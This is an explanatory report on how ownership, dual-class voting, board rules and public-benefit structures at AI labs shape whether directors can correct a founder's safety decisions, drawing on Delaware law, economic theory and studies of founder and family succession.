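# Ownership and board structure of AI labs and their effect on safety oversight

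## Who can overrule whom in a company

The ownership and board structure of an AI lab determines who can appoint, instruct and remove the people who run it. A lab, or developer, is a company that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Its leaders regularly make safety decisions, which are choices about whether to train, release, restrict, pause or withdraw a model given the harm it could do. When a leader gets such a decision wrong, regulators, courts or customers may eventually respond, but the people who can respond early are mostly inside the company or own part of it.

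Developers divide these powers differently. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry extra votes. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust with no claim on profits elects some of Anthropic's, as the blogger jeanne-s (2026) explains. All three companies are subject to ordinary company law, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is the law of Delaware, the US state where many American companies are incorporated.

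### From shareholders to the chief executive

Shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss her. She and the other officers run the company. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the certificate of incorporation (the company's founding charter) provides otherwise.

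Shareholders have no right to manage the business day to day, as the legal teaching text Open Casebook stresses, and this holds even for someone who owns most of the stock. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) covers a ruling in which Delaware's business court struck down an attempt by a majority holder to appoint officers directly. A majority holder can usually still choose the officers by first replacing the directors. Section 141(k) allows the holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote to remove any director, or the whole board, with or without cause. They can then elect directors who will appoint the officers they want. The main obstacle is a staggered board, where directors' terms end in different years. Unless the charter says otherwise, shareholders need cause to remove those directors early, so if the board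 is split into three equal groups, a majority holder may have to win two annual elections to replace most of the directors.

By default, a majority of a company's directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, three directors can therefore dismiss the chief executive at a meeting of four, unless the company's own rules require more. To act without a meeting, the board normally needs every director's consent, so a chief executive who sits on the board can block a dismissal by that route.

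The charter can also give some directors more votes than others, and it can let one class of stock elect its own directors, whom only that class can then remove without cause. A company can use these provisions to give board seats to a mission guardian. A mission guardian is a trust, foundation or board that can choose directors or block decisions, and that either has no cash stake (no share in the company's profits and value) or has a charitable duty.

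At a young private company, investors bargain for similar powers by contract. According to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025), venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares, which carry special rights, and insist on board seats. As a group they often end up with most of the votes, and they influence the hiring and firing of top executives through the board.

### How a small stake becomes a majority of votes

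When each share carries one vote, a shareholder needs more than half the shares to guarantee control. Dual-class shares let insiders control a company with a smaller stake. The company issues two or more classes of stock with different voting rights, and insiders usually keep the class with more votes. At SpaceX, for example, insider shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one (Reuters, *From Meta to SpaceX*, 2026).

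Suppose a company has 1,100 shares. The founder holds 100 with ten votes each, and the public holds 1,000 with one vote each, so each side has 1,000 votes. If the founder held 101 shares and the public held 999, the founder could win every vote by 1,010 to 999 while owning about 9.2% of the company.

More generally, let the founder hold a fraction x of all shares, each with k votes, and let every other share carry one vote. The founder's votes are then proportional to kx and everyone else's to 1 − x. The founder has a majority when kx > 1 − x, which rearranges to

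x > 1/(k + 1).

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs more than one eleventh (9.1%) of the shares to hold a majority of the votes. With twenty votes per share, the threshold falls to one twenty-first (4.8%). If both classes earn the same dividends per share, the founder's fraction of the shares is also their fraction of the dividends.

Real companies depart from this formula in two ways. Other people may hold some of the ten-vote shares, which raises the stake needed for a majority of votes. If ten-vote shares make up 20 of every 100 shares, those 100 shares carry 280 votes, and a single holder needs more than 14 ten-vote shares for a majority. Non-voting shares lower the stake needed. If two thirds of all shares carry no vote, someone who holds all the ten-vote shares needs only about 3% of the company's shares for a majority.

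Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) calculated in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* that in 2016 Zuckerberg needed at least 12.8% of the cash-flow rights in Facebook (now Meta) to keep a majority of the votes. His votes passed a reclassification plan that would have cut this minimum to about 4.3%, but Facebook shelved the plan in 2017 in the face of a shareholder lawsuit. Bebchuk and Kastiel also examined the governing documents of dual-class companies and found that over 80% would let the controller keep control with a stake below 10%. Snap's two founders, who each owned about 18% after it listed, could have kept control with a combined 2.8%. Some charters include a sunset, a rule that ends the special votes after a set time or event, such as the tenth anniversary of the listing.

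### Controllers, founders and hired managers

A controller is a person or body with enough votes to decide who sits on the board. No single percentage of votes defines control. The Delaware Code's rules on conflicts of interest treat anyone with a majority of the votes, or the right to choose a majority of the board, as a controlling stockholder. They also cover a holder of at least one third of the votes who has managerial authority, if the two together give the holder the same power as a majority.

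Even one third is a rough guide. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Voting Power* (2026) notes that small investors vote less often than institutions, so a large holder's share of the votes cast can exceed her share of the stock. If holders cast 70% of all possible votes, a 36% block makes up 51% of the votes cast. That block can win an election decided on votes cast, but it cannot by itself remove a director mid-term, because removal takes a majority of all the shares entitled to vote.

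Founder control means that one or more founders can decide shareholder votes. A controlling founder need not be chief executive, and many founders run companies they do not control. In a family firm, the founder's relatives own or vote a large stake, or hold top posts. A professional manager is a hired chief executive who is neither a founder nor a founder's relative. Her position depends heavily on whether she works under a controller who can replace the board at will or at a company with thousands of small shareholders and no controller.

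The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) normally requires a majority of independent directors, meaning board members with no job or material business tie at the company. Its *Listed Company Manual* rules out, for example, anyone the company has employed in the past three years and anyone who received more than $120,000 from it, excluding board fees, in any twelve-month period within those years. Because the exchange's stated concern is independence from management, a large shareholding does not by itself disqualify anyone, and a director who passes every test can still owe the seat to a controlling shareholder.

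A listed company is "controlled" if a person, a group or another company holds more than half the votes for directors. Such a company can opt out of many of the stock exchange's rules on board independence. It doesn't need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees to nominate directors and set executive pay. It must still have an audit committee of at least three independent directors, which oversees the accounts, the auditors and compliance with the law. A listed developer under founder control could therefore meet the exchange's rules with three independent directors, none of whom would have to know about AI.

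### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have fiduciary duties, the obligations of someone who looks after other people's property. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide, lists loyalty and care. Roughly, loyalty requires directors to put the company's interest ahead of their own, and care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. If they do both, courts generally leave the decision alone under the business judgment rule.

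The practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) gives the standard rule that directors must act in the stockholders' best interests. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's note, adds that directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other groups' interests only to the extent that doing so benefits the stockholders financially. This still leaves directors room to act on safety. A board that delays a dangerous model can argue that a disaster would ruin the company, and a court would probably accept the argument. Judges have also developed a duty to oversee safety, in cases from other industries. The board's argument is harder to make when the company would profit from the model and the harm would fall on outsiders.

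OpenAI and Anthropic have both chosen a form that loosens this constraint, the public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects. Delaware created the form in 2013 and made conversion easier in 2020. Nearly two dozen PBCs now trade on public markets or plan to soon, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*.

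The duty to balance does little to constrain a board that does not want to honour it. Directors owe no enforceable duty to the public or to anyone else the benefit would help. Their balancing decision stands if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They must report on the public benefit to stockholders every two years, but need not show the report to anyone else unless the company's own documents require it. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and at a private company those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is worth $100 billion, investors holding $2 billion of its stock would have to sue to make it put less weight on profit. Once a company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million of shares, whichever is less.

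Delaware's first ruling on these duties came only on July 29, 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, describe a company whose board agreed to a financing that would raise two existing investors' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, alleging among other things that the directors had not properly checked the market for better terms. The court dismissed the claims. It held that PBC directors selling control, unlike ordinary directors, do not have to seek only the best value for stockholders, and it applied the lenient statutory standard to their decision. The same standard should protect a board that turns down revenue for the sake of safety, as well as one that releases a model after considering the danger and writing down its reasons.

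### Where a safety decision gets made

Most safety decisions start well below the board. A research team tests a model, often during training, for abilities such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The team writes a risk assessment, usually against the company's own thresholds. Safety staff and senior managers argue over what the results mean and which safeguards would be enough. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what restrictions. A board committee may review the decision before it takes effect, or hear about it afterwards. A company can keep training a model, or use it internally, without anyone making a comparable decision.

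A board committee's powers depend on the resolution that created it. Delaware law lets a board give a committee nearly all of the board's own powers, or only an advisory role. At OpenAI, according to jeanne-s, the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company considers the model safe. The NYSE requires committees for audit, pay and nominations, but not for safety. Fan and Nguyen want company law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee.

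Any committee also depends on the information it receives. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. In a safety dispute, the officer who wrote the report may be the person whose judgement is in question.

### Four conditions for correcting a leader

Neither Delaware law nor the exchange rules contain a test of whether a board could in practice correct its chief executive on safety. Under the test used in the following sections, the board must learn of the error, have the legal power to act, be willing to use that power, and be able to make its decision hold. A board that meets all four conditions could correct its chief executive but may still be wrong about the model.

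A hypothetical developer has seven directors, one of whom is its founder and chief executive. Its testers find that a new model can break into hospital networks with little human help. The founder wrongly thinks they are exaggerating and sets a release date three weeks away.

In one scenario, the other directors never learn what the testers found. The testers' report is sixty pages long, but the summary in the board papers is that evaluations are complete and mitigations are in place. The directors rely on this summary, as the law allows, and discuss the budget instead of the findings.

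Even if a tester gets the full report to the board, the founder may be able to overrule the other directors. If all six of them want to delay, but the charter gives him seven votes as a director and each of them one, they lose seven to six. Delaware law permits such a charter, and their only remaining option is to persuade him.

Directors with enough votes to overrule a founder may still not do so, because of their ties to the founder or to investors. Suppose each director has one vote, and four of them together can stop a model's release. Two are old friends of the founder, and the other two represent investors who are about to sell shares at a price that assumes the launch goes ahead. All four could read the safety report, find it worrying, and still vote with the founder.

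Suppose five directors vote to delay a release and dismiss the founder when he refuses to comply. He holds 9.5% of the company in shares with ten votes each, which gives him 51% of the shareholder vote. Within days he removes the five directors and elects replacements, who reinstate him and approve the release. A dismissal can also be reversed when no shareholder has the votes to remove the board. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

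Founder control on its own weakens oversight at this last step, because the founder has enough votes to replace the directors. Directors keep their full legal power to say no for as long as they hold their seats. But a director who expects to be removed for voting against the founder, and then to see the decision reversed, has a reason not to cast that vote. Outsiders can't distinguish a board that stayed quiet for this reason from one that agreed with the founder.

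## What economic and legal theory predicts

A founder who can replace the board can overrule it whether the board is right or wrong. Theories of corporate control differ mainly over which case matters more. Most of these theories cover only shareholders' financial gains and losses, so they apply only partly to safety decisions, because many of the people harmed by a dangerous model will own no shares in the lab that released it.

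### Why investors might accept a founder's control

A founder who keeps a controlling block of shares has much of her wealth in one company and can't easily sell. Economists have mostly explained her choice by the private benefits of control, which are gains a controller gets from being in charge and does not share with the other owners. These include excessive pay, jobs for relatives, favourable deals with the controller's other businesses, and fame.

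In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani (2016) argue that a founder may want control even if she doesn't intend to enrich herself at other shareholders' expense. She has what they call an idiosyncratic vision, a plan that she believes will beat the market but can't prove to outsiders will work. If she is right, every shareholder profits in proportion to their stake. But the plan takes years, and if a product is late or sales disappoint, investors can't tell whether the founder is unlucky, incompetent or wrong about the whole idea. If they have control, they may dismiss her just before the plan would have worked.

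Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. The investors who controlled his first company wanted to sell cars immediately, while Ford wanted to perfect the design, and they eventually closed the business. At his second company, the investors replaced him after the same dispute. He insisted on keeping control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, which became one of the great successes of American business. The investors who had replaced him also did well, renaming his old company Cadillac and producing the car he had designed. Goshen and Hamdani's argument requires only that some founders succeed. They do not claim that founders are always right, or that anyone knows how often they are.

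That is a reasonable standard for investors who spread their money over a hundred companies, because one success can pay for many failures. It is a poor standard for the public because people harmed by an unsafe model get no share of the profits from other founders' successes. They also never agreed to the bargain, whereas investors choose whether to buy shares and at what price.

Ford quarreled with his investors because he wanted to delay a car that he thought wasn't ready. A lab founder who suspects that a model is dangerous, but can't yet prove it to investors, would likewise want control in order to delay its release. Control would equally protect a founder who refuses to believe the evidence of danger.

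A related argument is that control shields long projects from investors who want quick profits. Safety research may not pay off for years, and a controlling founder can fund it without worrying that she will lose her job if the share price falls. Goshen and Hamdani cite some evidence that markets can be short-sighted, including a study by Ladika and Sautner in which companies invested less when their managers' performance pay came due sooner. They also acknowledge that other scholars dispute the claim. Even if it is true, it supports founder control on safety only where the founder is more patient than the investors, and in a race between labs she may be less patient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that hedge funds have an incentive to take high risks because they earn a share of their clients' returns, and that a founder may expose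 the company to excessive risk in pursuit of a fanciful vision.

Goshen and Hamdani's defence of founder control is strongest when the founder owns most of the company's shares as well as most of its votes, because she then bears most of the losses from her own mistakes. They accept that dual-class shares are riskier for investors. Such shares give the founder the most freedom to pursue her vision, but her smaller stake means she has less to lose if it fails. Their article therefore only partly supports control by a founder with a 13% stake.

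Founders have been able to get such terms partly because they didn't need money from public investors. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), venture capital now pays for much of a company's growth before it lists. The listing then mainly lets early investors cash out, and the founder doesn't have to give up control to raise funds. Google's successful listing in 2004 encouraged other founders to use dual-class shares.

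### What a small stake does to a controller's choices

The opposing case starts from Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), which analyses agency costs, the losses that arise when people make decisions with other people's money. A founder who owns her whole company bears the full cost when it buys a $1 million jet. After selling 90% of the shares, she bears only $100,000 of that cost, so she is more likely to buy the jet. Investors can foresee this and pay less for the shares. The founder therefore bears the expected loss when she sells, which gives her a reason to accept audits and other limits on her conduct.

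This mechanism works only for losses that investors foresee, and only when the founder needs to sell them shares. It also does not protect members of the public whom a lab's model might harm. They do not set the price of the lab's shares, so a founder who endangers them does not have to accept a lower price.

Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, extended the analysis to controllers whom nobody can remove. Suppose a controller owns a fraction a of the company and enjoys a private benefit worth B to him. If he gave it up, the company's shares would rise in value by G. He would gain aG and lose B, so he gives it up only if

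aG > B, or G > B/a.

His lost benefit is also a cost, so the net gain to all the owners together, including him, is G − B. He gives up the benefit only if this net gain is larger than

B/a − B = B(1 − a)/a.

The net gain must exceed about 6.7 times B with a 13% stake and about 1.1 times B with a 48% stake. For example, if the controller values a pet project at $100 million, he will cancel it at a 13% stake only if cancelling adds more than $769 million to the value of the shares. The threshold falls to $208 million at a 48% stake and $100 million for a sole owner.

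The multiple grows faster as the stake shrinks. It rises from 1 to 1.5 when a stake falls from 50% to 40%, but from 9 to 19 when it falls from 10% to 5%. It is about 6.8 at the 12.8% stake that Zuckerberg needed to keep control of Facebook in 2016, and about 22 at the 4.3% stake that the abandoned share plan would have allowed. In the working-paper version, Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (1999) argue that separating votes from cash stakes can create agency costs ten times as large as those under a controller with most of the cash-flow rights.

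In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that the problem gets worse with time. A founder may be the best person to lead a company when it lists, but decades later the industry may have changed and the founder's abilities may have declined. Founders also tend to sell shares as they get older, which weakens their incentive to run the company well. Permanent dual-class stock lets them keep their posts despite poor performance, which is known as entrenchment. A founder won't give up the special votes even if this would make the company more valuable, because he would lose all the private benefits of control and receive only a fraction of the gain. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore favour sunsets that only the other shareholders can vote to extend.

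A ten-year sunset would do little about a founder's bad safety decision in year three. Most AI labs are young, so the argument about ageing founders matters less for them than the argument about small stakes.

All of this assumes that the controller has private benefits worth protecting. Courts can stop some of these benefits, such as a contract that overpays the controller's other company, but they can't stop a founder from enjoying fame or wanting to be first. Goshen and Hamdani assume that founders value control only for the returns it brings. This is hard to believe of everyone who runs an AI lab, since the position brings public attention and political influence. If a founder badly wants to release the first model of its kind, doing so is a private benefit, and the company may have to lose several times what that benefit is worth to him before he gives it up.

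### Harm to people outside the company

A larger cash stake gives a leader more reason to avoid losses to the company, but no reason to avoid harm that the company never has to pay for. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a lab $1 billion before any costs of harm, and would do $5 billion of expected harm to outsiders. If lawsuits, fines and lost customers cost the lab 10% of that $5 billion, it would still come out $500 million ahead. A founder with a 13% stake would gain $65 million from the release, while a sole owner would gain all $500 million and so, if anything, have a stronger financial reason to go ahead.

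A larger stake can deter a founder from a harmful release when the lab itself would lose money. If the lab had to bear 40% of the harm, or $2 billion, the release would cost it a net $1 billion. A founder who values being first at $200 million would still release the model with a 13% stake, because his share of the loss would be $130 million. With a 48% stake his share would be $480 million, so he would hold the model back.

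A larger stake therefore aligns a leader's interests with those of the company's investors, but with the public's only as far as the company pays for the harm it does. In a catastrophe, the company would pay for very little of the harm, because it can't pay out more than it has and its shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Even a leader who was among the victims would bear only one person's share of the harm.

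By the same arithmetic, a small stake can also favour safety. If a six-month delay costs the lab $1 billion, a founder with a 13% stake loses $130 million, so a founder who cares about the public can be cautious at a fairly low personal cost. The smaller the stake, the more the founder's other goals can influence the decision, and neither investors nor the public can be sure what those goals are.

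### When founders hand over the company

Burkart, Panunzi and Shleifer's *Family Firms* (2003) models how a founder chooses a successor. In the model, a professional manager is better at running the company than the founder's heir, but might divert its money to himself. How much he can take depends on how well the law protects shareholders.

Where the law protects shareholders very well, the founder hires a professional manager and sells her shares to the public. With somewhat weaker protection, she still hires a professional, but the family keeps a large block of shares to monitor him. If protection is very weak, a professional could take so much from the company that the founder is better off leaving it to her heir. A founder who also enjoys seeing her family in charge will hire an outsider only if he is a much better manager.

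American law protects shareholders fairly well, so on this model the founders of US labs should eventually hand over to professional managers and sell most of their shares. But Goshen and Hamdani point out that controlling shareholders remain common in the United States, which suggests that founders have other reasons to stay. The model also assumes that the founder can tell who would run the company most profitably and chooses a successor on that basis. Laws that stop a hired manager from stealing do not stop him from taking risks with the public's safety, and a founder choosing only for profitability would have no reason to consider how a successor would handle those risks.

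### Why a strict board may hear less

Adams and Ferreira's *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) concerns how much a chief executive tells the directors, who both advise and monitor him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the directors can also use the information to interfere with his plans. He therefore has less reason to confide in an independent board, which monitors more closely. Shareholders can be better off with a friendlier board, because he tells it more when it interferes less.

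The four conditions for correcting a leader can therefore conflict in safety decisions. Suppose a lab replaces the founder's friends on the board with directors who are willing to stop a release. The founder may respond by giving them a sixty-page testing report two days before the meeting, or by not mentioning early results. The new board would be more willing to stop an unsafe release but less likely to have the information it needs to recognize one.

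The trade-off depends on the chief executive being the directors' main source of information. A lab can weaken it by having its testers or a paid outside evaluator report directly to a board committee. The trade-off also depends on the chief executive wanting the board's advice enough to share information in return. He may want advice on business strategy but think the directors have little to teach him about technical safety, in which case he has no reason to confide even in a friendly board.

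### Guardians without a cash stake

If founders and investors both have reasons to ignore the public, a lab can give power to people with no financial interest in it. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) examines whether this should work in principle. It does not test this against the record of OpenAI and Anthropic, because two companies are too few to separate the effects of their structure from those of everything else about them.

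Weiss's main doubt is that formal control may not give a mission guardian much real power. A start-up needs money and computing power, and whoever supplies them can threaten to stop. Venture capital firms usually invest in stages, which lets them attach conditions to each new round. Large technology companies can supply both money and computing power. Founders can threaten to leave and take key staff with them. Hamdani and Kastiel's *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) supports this last point by arguing that star chief executives have power over boards that does not come from a formal say in choosing directors.

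Weiss gives a numerical example of why even a perfectly public-spirited guardian might give in to an investor. A start-up could release a product now or first add a safety feature, which would raise the product's net value to society by 10. An investor the start-up depends on threatens to cut off funding unless it releases the product immediately. If the start-up closes, the value to society is zero.

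| Value if released now | Value with the safety feature | Guardian's choice without the threat | Guardian's choice under the threat | Loss to society from the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Don't release | Don't release | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature, then release | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature, then release | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the bottom row, the guardian gives in because an imperfect product is better for society than none. Weiss concludes that only a guardian determined to minimise risk above all else could ignore such threats, and that this kind of guardian would also be bad for society.

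The example assumes that the investor would carry out the threat, but the investor may be bluffing, since it would lose its own money if the company closed. In the bottom row, giving in is worth 5 and holding out is worth 15 if the investor backs down. The guardian therefore does better on average by holding out if the chance of the investor backing down is more than one in three. A rule that forbids release without the safety feature could also help, because an investor gains nothing by threatening a guardian who cannot comply. The threat is also weaker against a company with several sources of money and computing power. Weiss accepts that guardians can do more where a start-up depends less on any single backer.

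Weiss also doubts that guardians would judge safety better than founders do. A leader can harm the public through a conflict of interest or an honest mistake, and removing the financial interest addresses only the conflict. He distinguishes technical skill, knowing how a system behaves, from policy skill, knowing what it could do to society. Losing control of an AI system that aims nuclear missiles would obviously be a disaster, but judging how likely this is takes technical skill. An algorithm that picks music is easier to understand, but its effects on culture are harder to foresee. Founders who have worked on a system for years usually know more about it than part-time directors, so a guardian may block a safe product because she suspects that the founder's assurances are self-interested. She has less reason to doubt a founder who warns that a profitable product is dangerous.

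This argument fits a small start-up better than a large lab. Weiss says the founder's advantage is greatest before there is a product, when outsiders have nothing to inspect. In a company with thousands of employees, the founder, like the guardian, may not have tested the model, and both depend on reports from the same staff. The founder's knowledge can also make him overconfident, especially if he has a lot of money at stake.

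Weiss thinks a company's legal form matters less. Even directors of an ordinary company have room to act on safety, and venture capital firms want other founders to keep accepting their money, so they rarely sue founders. An ordinary company can also use its charter to give a guardian a veto over specified decisions, or do so by contract under section 122(18), a recent addition to Delaware law. Such a veto would be more useful against a dangerous release than a general duty to balance interests. Delaware's courts have not settled how far these contracts can go when they conflict with directors' duties to shareholders.

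### How a profit cap changes the appetite for risk

OpenAI used to limit how much its investors and employees could earn. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit. One aim was to make people with a stake in the company less inclined to put profit before safety.

Weiss argues that a cap can have the opposite effect. In his example, a start-up is worth $100 million and has two equal owners, either of whom can veto a safety feature. The feature would protect the public, and it has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. An owner without a cap gains $2.5 million on average and votes for it. An owner with a cap of $50 million already expects that amount. She would still get $50 million if the company's value rose but only $45 million if it fell, so she loses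 $2.5 million on average and votes against the feature unless she cares enough about the public. A cap of $500 million would be too high to affect her choice, and with a cap of $5 million she would get $5 million either way.

The result depends on treating the safety feature as a gamble. Suppose instead that the start-up is equally likely to be worth $120 million or $80 million without the feature, and would certainly be worth $98 million with it. An uncapped half-owner expects $50 million without the feature and $49 million with it, so he votes against it. A half-owner whose payout is capped at $50 million expects only $45 million without the feature, because the cap reduces her share of the good outcome from $60 million to $50 million. She still expects $49 million with the feature, so she votes for it. A cap near the expected payout makes owners averse to financial risk, which helps safety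 when the dangerous choice is also the bigger financial gamble for the company.

A cap also works only on those who make their money through their shares. A technology company may invest in a lab mainly to get early access to its models or to sell it computing power, and a cap on returns limits neither benefit. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds by Strebulaev and Wang, only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims. Deals involving corporate investors made up 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023 up to mid-October, according to PitchBook figures that Weiss cites. A founder who owns part of a supplier can also profit from the lab's growth without holding any of its shares.

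Caps and guardians also make it harder to raise money and hire staff. Weiss thinks that famous founders can persuade investors to accept these structures, but that a typical start-up can't. He counts the resulting delay to useful products as a loss to society and concludes that governments should not treat such structures as a standard for AI companies. This seems right for a typical start-up building an ordinary product, but when a lab's next model might do serious harm, a delay could also be a benefit, and his argument gives no way to tell whether that benefit is larger than the loss.

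## Natural experiments on founders, heirs and hired managers

Economists have tried to determine whether companies do better under founders, heirs or professional managers. Comparing average profits under each kind of leader is misleading, because a company's results also affect who leads it. If boards dismiss founders when sales collapse and keep them when sales boom, the founders still in charge will have good records even if they did little to cause the boom.

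The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2009) found in *Understanding the relationship between founder-CEOs and firm performance* that founders in large US corporations are more likely to step down as chief executive after unusually good or unusually bad results. Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, reports a similar pattern among 4,172 Danish start-ups. So it is unsurprising that simple comparisons disagree. Fitzgerald (2022), in *Til Death Do Us Part*, lists several studies in which founder chief executives did better than others and several in which they did worse.

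A natural experiment avoids this problem by using a chance event that changes who leads some companies and is unrelated to how well they were doing. Researchers have used deaths, changes in state law and the sex of a chief executive's first child.

### What a first-born son does to a Danish company

Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006), in *Inside the Family Firm*, studied 5,334 changes of chief executive at Danish companies between 1994 and 2002. Using Denmark's civil register, they found that a third of the successors were related to the departing executive by blood or marriage. Most of the companies were small, with average assets of about $1.4 million where a relative took over and $8 million where a hired manager did.

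The measure of performance was operating return on assets, which is profit before interest and tax divided by the value of the company's assets. The average was 6.5%. From the three years before a succession to the three years after it, this return rose by 1.3 percentage points relative to the industry under hired managers and hardly changed under relatives. But the companies that chose relatives were smaller and more profitable even before the succession. Perhaps families appoint a son when the business is healthy and hire a manager when it is in trouble.

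Bennedsen and his colleagues needed an instrumental variable, something that made a family successor more likely but had no other connection to the company's prospects. They chose the sex of the departing executive's first child, which is close to random. Over 80% of these executives had their first child before 1980, when few parents could learn a baby's sex before birth. Companies whose departing leader had a first-born son did not differ significantly in size, age or profitability from those whose leader had a first-born daughter. The two groups of leaders also had the same number of children on average and the same divorce rate.

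The first child's sex affected who took over. A relative became chief executive in 39.0% of the companies where the first child was a boy and 29.4% of those where it was a girl. The change in profitability after the succession was 1.2 percentage points lower where the first child was a boy.

That gap is an average over all the companies, most of which would have made the same choice either way. Out of every 100, about 29 would have appointed a relative even if the first child was a girl, and 61 would have hired a manager even if it was a boy. The child's sex changed the decision in only about ten. If it affected profits solely through the choice of successor, those ten must account for the whole gap. The effect of a family successor on them is therefore

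−1.20 ÷ 0.0955 ≈ −12.6 percentage points,

where 0.0955 is the more exact difference between the two shares of family successions.

The estimate drops to about 9 points after adjusting for the company's size, age and earlier profitability, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 16 points. A 9-point fall would exceed the average company's return, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size. Bennedsen and his colleagues claim only a fall of "at least four percentage points".

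The calculation relies on two assumptions. The first is that no family appoints a relative only because the first child is a girl, which would be the reverse of the usual pattern. The second is that a first-born son affects the company's profits only by making a family succession more likely. *Planning for Family Succession*, a newer study, gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. It found that sons and daughters of departing chief executives already differed in income, board seats and shareholdings well before the succession. A father who spends years preparing his son might also run the company differently in the meantime. However, the Danish companies with first-born sons did not perform measurably better or worse before the handover, and the gap opened only around the succession.

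The newer study also disagrees with the Danish result, because other relatives appeared to do worse than professional managers but the departing executive's own children did not. In Denmark, the first child's sex changed only how often children took over, so the estimated harm comes from children. Perhaps the sons who got the job only because they were born first were worse managers than the heirs whom families would have chosen anyway. Bennedsen and his colleagues looked for signs of this but found that first-born sons had about as much education and management experience as other family successors.

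### Why heirs might do worse

One explanation is that a family has few candidates to choose from. In Denmark, 45% of hired managers had attended college, compared with 28% of relatives, and 29% had recently run another company, compared with 15%. The estimated harm from a family successor was largest in industries with highly educated workers, at about 16 points. In industries where family successions were common, the estimate was smaller and could have been due to chance. *Underperformance in family successions* (2025), which covers 2,400 successions in Norway, offers another explanation, which is that heirs lack work experience outside the family company, a problem a family could fix while still preferring an heir.

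The Danish gap was about the same where a member of the departing executive's family stayed on the board. This suggests that a family can benefit from hiring a professional manager without leaving the company altogether. Bennedsen and his colleagues lacked detailed data on who owned the shares, so the result doesn't show how much say these relatives had.

Pérez-González (2006), in *Inherited Control and Firm Performance*, studied 335 changes of chief executive at much larger companies. These were listed US companies that had a large shareholder, a founder still involved, or several relatives in senior roles or among the shareholders. In 122 cases the new chief executive was related to the old one, to a founder or to a large shareholder. These heirs took over at an average age of 43, eight years younger than the other new chief executives.

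He had no random event to use, so he compared each company's results before and after the succession. Operating return on assets fell by 1.9 percentage points under heirs and barely changed under unrelated successors. The difference of 2.1 points was about 15% of the companies' return before the succession.

He then divided the heirs by whether they had attended one of 189 selective US colleges, to test if families were favouring relatives over better candidates. The 54 heirs with no record of attending one accounted for the entire decline, while the other 68 did about as well as unrelated successors. Attending a selective college made no such difference among unrelated successors, presumably because they had to prove themselves in other jobs first.

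This is good evidence that some families appoint weak heirs, but it is less convincing than random assignment would be. A family willing to appoint a weak heir may also run the company badly in other ways. The sample includes only companies founded before 1971 that were still operating in 1994, so it leaves out any that an heir had ruined by then.

Pérez-González estimates that families value the pleasure of seeing a relative in charge at 15% or more of the company's worth. Directors and officers together held about 32% of the shares at the companies that chose heirs, so other shareholders bore more than two thirds of any loss. Theories of small cash stakes predict this problem.

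### When a founder dies

Heirs usually replace someone near retirement, but *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) measures what founders contribute to young companies by examining Norwegian start-ups after nearly 1,500 founders had died. According to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, Becker and Hvide searched the tax records of 73,000 firms that started between 1999 and 2015, and counted anyone with at least 10% of the initial shares as a founder. They compared each firm's accounts before and after the death. Deaths suit this comparison better than dismissals, which are more often a response to poor sales.

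Growth and profitability fell sharply and did not recover. Small start-ups often closed, while larger ones mostly survived but grew less. Sales fell by about 60% on average. The University of Warwick's *Entrepreneurs really do matter as study shows 60% sales drop* reports that employment fell by around 17% in an earlier version of the study. Even firms more than eight years old suffered a major setback.

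These were tiny companies. In the earlier version, three quarters had four or fewer employees in their first year, according to VoxEU's *Do entrepreneurs matter*. In a firm that size, the founder may be the only person who knows the customers or can make the product.

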